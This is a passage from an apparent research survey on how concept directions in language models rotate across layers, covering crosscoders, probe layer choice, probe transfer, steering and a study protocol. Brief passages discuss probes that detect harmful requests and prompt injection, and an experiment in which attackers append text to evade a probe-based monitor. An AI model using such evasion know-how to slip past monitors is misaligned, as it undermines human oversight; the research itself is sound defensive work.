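In Pythia-410M, a standard crosscoder had an average norm coherence above 7 but an average functional coherence of only about 2. Most features therefore appeared to span all eight layers, although their strengths depended on one or two. Features with low functional coherence tended to detect surface patterns such as digits or closing brackets.

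This doesn't prove that the model represents those features at only one or two layers, because functional coherence describes only which layers the crosscoder relies on. If all eight layers contain the same information, the encoder can read it from just one of them.

#### What this means for claims about direction

This finding changes how we should interpret a crosscoder's directions. If a feature is either off (0) or on (1) and does not overlap with other features, the direction d(l) that best reconstructs layer l is a difference-in-means direction, with labels from the crosscoder instead of a person. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so this is only approximately true of them. If a feature's strength depends almost entirely on layer 10, its direction at layer 15 shows how layer 15's activations differ between tokens where layer 10's activations turn the feature on and tokens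 where they don't.

A stable direction would then mean that this average difference points the same way at both layers, which wouldn't show that layer 15 still represents the same feature. The direction could also turn because of anything the model inferred between the two layers. For instance, if the crosscoder detects digits at layer 10, the model may have predicted by layer 15 that a unit of measurement comes next, and d(15) would include that prediction.

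The drift that Lindsey and colleagues observed is therefore still informative about average activations, but it is weaker evidence that one feature persists through the model while changing direction. Demou and colleagues didn't test the Anthropic crosscoder, which covered all layers and limited the number of active features differently, so its features may depend on more layers than the features they tested.

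#### Crosscoders that use more layers

Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder by building every feature's weights at all layers from a smaller set of shared components, and by randomly hiding 5% of the layer inputs during training so that features had to be readable from more than one layer. Together, the changes roughly doubled functional coherence, while the shared components alone left it at about 2. Some features in Gemma 2 2B, such as one for US states and cities, reached a coherence of almost 7.

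Using more layers did not by itself make the features better detectors. On six classification tasks in Pythia-410M, the best single feature from a standard crosscoder had an average F1 score (which balances misses and false alarms) of 47, compared with 65 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. Shared components alone raised the crosscoder's score to 74, but adding random hiding lowered it to 68.

The new crosscoders are a promising way to measure rotation, but Demou and colleagues' two coherence measures don't include angles between layers. The shared components also tie the features' directions together, so a rotation common to many features could come partly from the crosscoder's design. An ordinary crosscoder trained with the same random hiding would be a useful comparison.

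Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained a separate dictionary at each layer to predict the feature strengths at the next layer. In eight models, this linked features at adjacent layers more closely than earlier methods did. But they measured these links by comparing a decoder direction with the next layer's encoder weights. Because that decoder already predicts the next layer's activation, the comparison doesn't show how far a direction has turned between the two layers.

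### Comparison with labelled concepts

In both the crosscoder results and the probe studies, directions change with depth but stay related from one layer to the next. This agreement makes it unlikely that the change appears only because of the labels or texts researchers chose for their probes. However, the two kinds of evidence are not fully independent, since crosscoder directions are close to differences in means. The crosscoder results also suggest that the amount of rotation varies widely between features.

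The label-free studies don't establish how fast a typical direction turns, because none of them reports an average angle to compare with those Gangloff measured for mathematical concepts. They also can't show whether directions jump suddenly. When features disappear between two layers, the cause could be a jump or differences between separately trained dictionaries.

It is also unclear how much of the drift in crosscoder features is a shared rotation of the whole space. A crosscoder suits the held-out rotation test from the previous section because it provides thousands of directions at every layer. Researchers would need to choose features that depend on both layers, or the test would mainly show how average activations change.

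Crosscoders could also test Poulis and colleagues' two-feature explanation for why truth probes seem to rotate across layers in Llama 3.1 8B. If a crosscoder found both features, and each kept its direction while their relative strengths changed, that would support the explanation. If the general truth feature itself rotated, changing strengths could not fully explain the probes' apparent rotation.

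## Which layer should a probe come from, and can it be carried to another?

A layer somewhat past the middle of a language model usually works well for a probe, and the exact layer rarely matters much. A probe trained at one layer can often be used at a similar layer with little loss, but training a new probe there usually works better if the labelled texts are still available.

### Is it worth waiting until a direction settles?

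Concept directions rotate across layers, so it might be best to take a direction from the layer where the rotation stops. Henry tested this idea using the segments described earlier, which divide a network around the peaks of a separation score. One option is to take the direction at the peak. The other is to take it at the segment's last layer, where it may have settled, and apply it at the next layer. If the segment ends at the model's last layer, the direction is both taken and applied there.

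To compare the two options, Henry removed each direction from the activations and measured how much of the separation between the classes survived. For a direction u of length 1, the altered activation is

x′ = x − (u · x)u,

which has no component along u. Henry did this at one layer per segment, let the rest of the network run on the altered activations, and computed the separation score at the final layer. If the score was 5 without the removal and 2 with it, 40% of the separation remained. The direction that left less separation counted as the better one.

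Removing the later directions left less separation in 341 of 493 comparisons (69.2%). In the 23 models for which Henry reports the size of the difference, it left about 8 percentage points less on average. Excluding 21 cases in which removing the concept's direction didn't reduce the separation, doing so cut it by an average of 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for random directions.

However, removing a concept at a later layer has a built-in advantage, because fewer layers remain that could write it back before the final measurement. Henry repeated the comparison with control layers at a similar depth, chosen without regard to whether the direction had settled. With one control layer per segment, the later directions did better in only 263 of 493 comparisons (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance, so the original advantage seems to come from depth.

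The first version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion, which version 2 withdrew. The first version reported that removing settled directions reduced separation by 32.5 percentage points more than a control it described as depth-matched. But the control removed a direction at only one layer, at an average of 36% of the model's depth, while the main method removed directions at an average of 2.57 layers, at a mean depth of 64%.

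Version 2 also withdrew the claim that directions stay stable from the end of a segment to the output. Henry had compared each direction only with the one at the next layer. When segments that end at the last layer were left out, the average cosine was 0.83, an angle of 34 degrees, so many directions were still turning.

The new control also has a weakness. No layer comes after the last one, so 453 of the 493 comparisons used at least one control layer from inside a segment. In the other 40, the later directions did better 16 times. This is no evidence that settling helps, but 40 comparisons are too few to rule out a small benefit.

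The choice between the two layers makes little difference for detection. In six models, Henry fitted difference-in-means directions at both layers and tested each on held-out passages at its own layer. The AUROC differed by about 0.006 on average, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. The supposed settling layer was also hard to locate reliably. When Henry estimated it separately on two halves of the data, the estimates agreed for only 55.2% of concept-model pairs.

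### The best depth for detection

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 144,000 probe evaluations on 15 vision models and nine language models. The language models were Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On 24 text-classification tasks, the best layer to probe was about 70% of the way through the Qwen models and about halfway through the Llama and Gemma models.

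Moving a residual-stream probe from the last layer to 60% of the depth improved accuracy in eight of the nine models, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. In the smallest Llama model, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A larger gain of 2.0 to 3.5 points came from also changing what the probe reads. These probes read the normalised copy of the residual stream that the model makes partway through each layer as input for the multilayer perceptron.

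Normalisation gives the vectors of different tokens a similar size. This may help because the probes used an average over all tokens, which a few very large vectors could otherwise dominate. Odonnat and colleagues chose this location after seeing the test results, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

In the vision models, the best depth also depended on how unusual the test images were. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary small photographs and tested them on versions with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. The best depth moved earlier as the corruption became more severe. In a separate experiment, probes on data very different from a vision model's pretraining data worked best at intermediate layers. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on that data, probe accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers.

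Neither experiment was run on language models, so it is unknown whether, for example, a truth probe for unusual prompts should come from an earlier layer than one for ordinary prompts.

#### Choosing the layer without using the test data

If researchers test every layer and report the best score, that score will be slightly too high, because it is partly due to chance. To avoid this, they can choose the layer on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the two procedures for probes at 12 layers per model. Reporting the best layer's test score inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. A bias of this size can matter when two layers differ by only a percentage point or two.

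Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, chose layers in a similar way for probes that detect harmful requests. As different prompts were held out for testing, the best layer on the remaining prompts ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 45 in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B. This wide range suggests that many layers work about equally well. If so, a layer near the middle of the good range is a sensible choice, because its probe is likely to work at the layers on either side.

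### Four ways to carry a probe

Running a text through a model produces activations at every layer, so training a new probe at another layer takes little extra work. Carrying an old probe over is useful mainly when the labelled texts are no longer available, or for studying how the representation changes across layers.

| Method | Data needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the probe unchanged | None | The old direction no longer separates the classes, or an offset has made the threshold wrong |
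| Refit only the threshold | A few labelled examples at the new layer | The probe no longer ranks examples correctly |
| Carry the direction through a map | Unlabelled texts at both layers | The map distorts the direction, or the concept first appears between the layers |
| Train one probe on several layers | Labelled examples at all those layers | The directions differ too much, or some layers have much larger activations |

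#### Copying the probe unchanged

Copying a probe works best between layers with similar representations, which aren't always the nearest ones. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, copying worked between distant late layers of Gemma-3-27B but not between its early and late layers.

Tsatsos's main experiment shows that a probe can still work after a moderate rotation of the concept direction. Tsatsos copied probes from four base models to the same layer in two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The difference-in-means directions rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the copied probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

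This small loss is roughly what we would expect from the geometry. If the noise has the same size in every direction, turning the concept direction by an angle θ multiplies the gap between the classes' average scores by cos θ. If the native probe has an AUROC of 0.98, the copied probe would score 0.96 after a turn of 30 degrees, 0.85 after 60 and 0.70 after 75.

In the reasoning models, the formula predicts that the copied probes keep 82 to 86% of the gap, and Tsatsos found they kept 88 to 98%. The angles are similar to the 26 to 28 degrees that Gangloff measured between adjacent layers, so copying a probe to an adjacent layer may preserve a similar share of the gap. The formula is less useful over longer distances because real noise is very uneven.

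#### Refitting only the threshold

A threshold should suit the texts the probe will be used on, even if the probe stays at its own layer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* used prompts from a different dataset to set a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. On the test prompts, the false-alarm rate was 31% for probes transferred from another model and 27% for native probes, so most of the problem didn't come from the transfer.

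Setting the threshold on harmless prompts from the test dataset brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%. The carried probes then caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for native probes. This calibration needs only negative examples, which are often easier to collect than positive ones.

#### Carrying the direction through a map

Given a map between two layers, we can compute the probe's weights for the new layer using the algebra in the section on shared maps. The texts used to fit the map don't need labels and can be about other concepts, as in Gangloff's held-out test.

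The most detailed evidence on carrying probes this way again comes from transfer between models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* fitted rotations on 600 unlabelled sentences for 30 ordered pairs of models. On three of its four main tasks, difference-in-means probes kept at least 94% of their native AUROC above chance. On the fourth, which tests whether answers are truthful, they kept about 86%.

Maps more flexible than a rotation predicted the other model's activations on ordinary sentences more closely, but they carried probes less well. Their predictions had an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.71 with the true activations, compared with 0.60 for the rotation. The probes they carried had a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for probes carried by the rotation.

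*Train Once, Transfer Where?* traces this to directions along which ordinary text varies little. A flexible map can shrink these directions with almost no effect on its average error, but a probe may depend on them. A rotation does not shrink any direction within the space it covers. Rescaling the axes by their variance before rotating also reduced transfer, although a similar correction helped Murphy and Brostow carry steering vectors between models. A map's fit to ordinary text is a poor guide to how well it will carry a probe, so it is better to test the map on concepts left out of the fit.

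The choice of texts used to fit the map also matters. In one test on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model reads, the AUROC was 0.78 with a map fitted on 600 sentences of plain prose and 0.89 with one fitted on 600 texts drawn from prose, code, dialogue and several languages.

Even a good map between layers saves only a modest number of labels. On the four main tasks, a carried probe did about as well as a new probe trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples.

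#### Training one probe on several layers

The simplest way to make a probe work at several layers is to pool activations from those layers into one training set. If the same texts are used at every layer, the pooled difference-in-means direction is the average of the layers' separate differences. For example, two layers might have perpendicular concept directions, equal noise in every direction, and an AUROC of 0.998 for each layer's own probe. A probe copied from one layer to the other would then score 0.50, while the pooled probe would score 0.98 at both.

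A pooled probe fits each layer less well as more layers are added. With 16 mutually perpendicular directions, it would have a cosine of only 0.25 with each one and an AUROC of 0.76. Layers with larger activations also dominate the average. If activations at the second of two layers are eight times as large as at the first, the probe's AUROC at the first layer falls to 0.64. Centring each layer's activations and dividing them by their typical size would prevent this.

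Pooling layers also doesn't guarantee that a probe will work at layers it wasn't trained on. The Greek word-order probe of Zacharopoulos and colleagues, trained on layers 20 to 31 together, ranked sentences worse than chance at many earlier layers, even though its inputs were only four summary statistics rather than full activations.

A monitor that can read several layers can instead combine separate probes, one for each layer. This makes the monitor more robust, but it doesn't produce a single probe that works at every layer. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, attackers had 20 attempts to evade a carried probe by adding text to the end of a prompt. Combining four layers reduced the resulting loss of AUROC by 35% compared with using one layer.

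### Does the model use the direction?

A probe from layer 10 may still work at layer 30 simply because what layer 10 added is still in the residual stream. Accurate transfer doesn't show that layer 30 or any later layer uses that information. To test whether one does, researchers have to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model's output changes.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, did this with features from sparse autoencoders. They gave models a passage in which a false answer replaced the true one, and kept the questions that the models still answered from memory. Then they looked for features whose directions, when added at the prompt's last token, made the models answer from the passage instead.

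In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, one of the strongest features came from layer 28. Adding its direction at earlier layers had a comparably strong effect. The researchers also looked for the most similar features in other layers' dictionaries. These features tended to be less similar to the layer-28 feature, and to have weaker steering effects, the farther their layer was from layer 28.

The experiment shows that a late direction can steer the model when added at an earlier layer, but not that the earlier layers use it. Much of a vector added at layer 25 may still be there at layer 28, so the later layers could produce the whole effect. In Oskin's small model, the change caused by an added vector still had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with that vector three layers later.

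The added vector was also very strong. When testing single features in this model, Zhang and colleagues used twice the feature's highest recorded activation. The direction may never be nearly that active at layer 25 in ordinary use.

One way to find out where the effect arises is to add the vector at layer 25 and subtract it just before layer 28. If the effect disappears, it depended on the vector reaching the later layers. If it remains, the layers in between must have responded to the vector.

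A second test removes the direction at layer 25 in ordinary runs, without adding anything first. If this changes the answers much more than removing random directions does, that would suggest the model normally relies on that component. If nothing changes, the model may not need the direction, or the estimate of the direction may be poor. Henry reports that removing the estimated direction in Gemma-2-2B left a probe's AUROC at about 0.95, while the same procedure in GPT-2 reduced it from 0.995 to 0.64. The directions that failed the split-half test also came from Gemma-2-2B.

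A direction from one layer may not always steer well at other layers. In a preliminary experiment on sentiment in a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, Henry reports that a fixed direction had almost no effect late in the network. Using each layer's own direction had the strongest effect there of all the methods tried. The experiment covered only one concept in one model, but it suggests that rotation can matter more for steering than for detection. The layer for an intervention should therefore be chosen by testing the intervention, not by probe accuracy.

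### A protocol for a cross-layer study

All the measurements can use activations from a single run of the model over the labelled texts, with the same prompt format and token position throughout. For 2,000 texts and all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes per number. Closely related texts, such as a statement and its negation, should be kept together in either the training data or the test data.

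1. Fit a probe at every layer with the same method and the same penalty on large weights. Report its native accuracy and AUROC on held-out texts, and mark the layers where the concept is barely readable.

2. Test every probe at every layer and publish the full transfer matrix, stating which axis is the training layer. Give the raw AUROC as well as the score relative to the test layer's own probe.

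3. Report accuracy with the copied threshold and with a threshold refitted at the test layer.

4. Compute signed cosines between the difference-in-means directions of all pairs of layers. Plot the adjacent-layer cosines separately, because a heat map can make gradual turning look like a jump.

5. Split the training texts in half many times to find the range of cosines between two estimates at the same layer. For each pair of layers, compare a direction from one half with a direction from the other half. Treat a low cosine as rotation only if it falls clearly below the range that estimation error would produce.

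6. Repeat the analysis with randomly shuffled labels. The AUROC should be close to 0.5 on held-out texts, and the cosines show how similar two layers' directions look when there is no concept at all. Real but unrelated labels are a useful addition. Tsatsos built 38 control directions this way and found that, in the reasoning models, they turned about as much as the direction for harmful requests.

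7. Fit a map between the layers on texts unrelated to the concept, and carry both the concept's direction and the control directions through it. Only a clearly larger remaining angle for the concept suggests a change specific to that concept.
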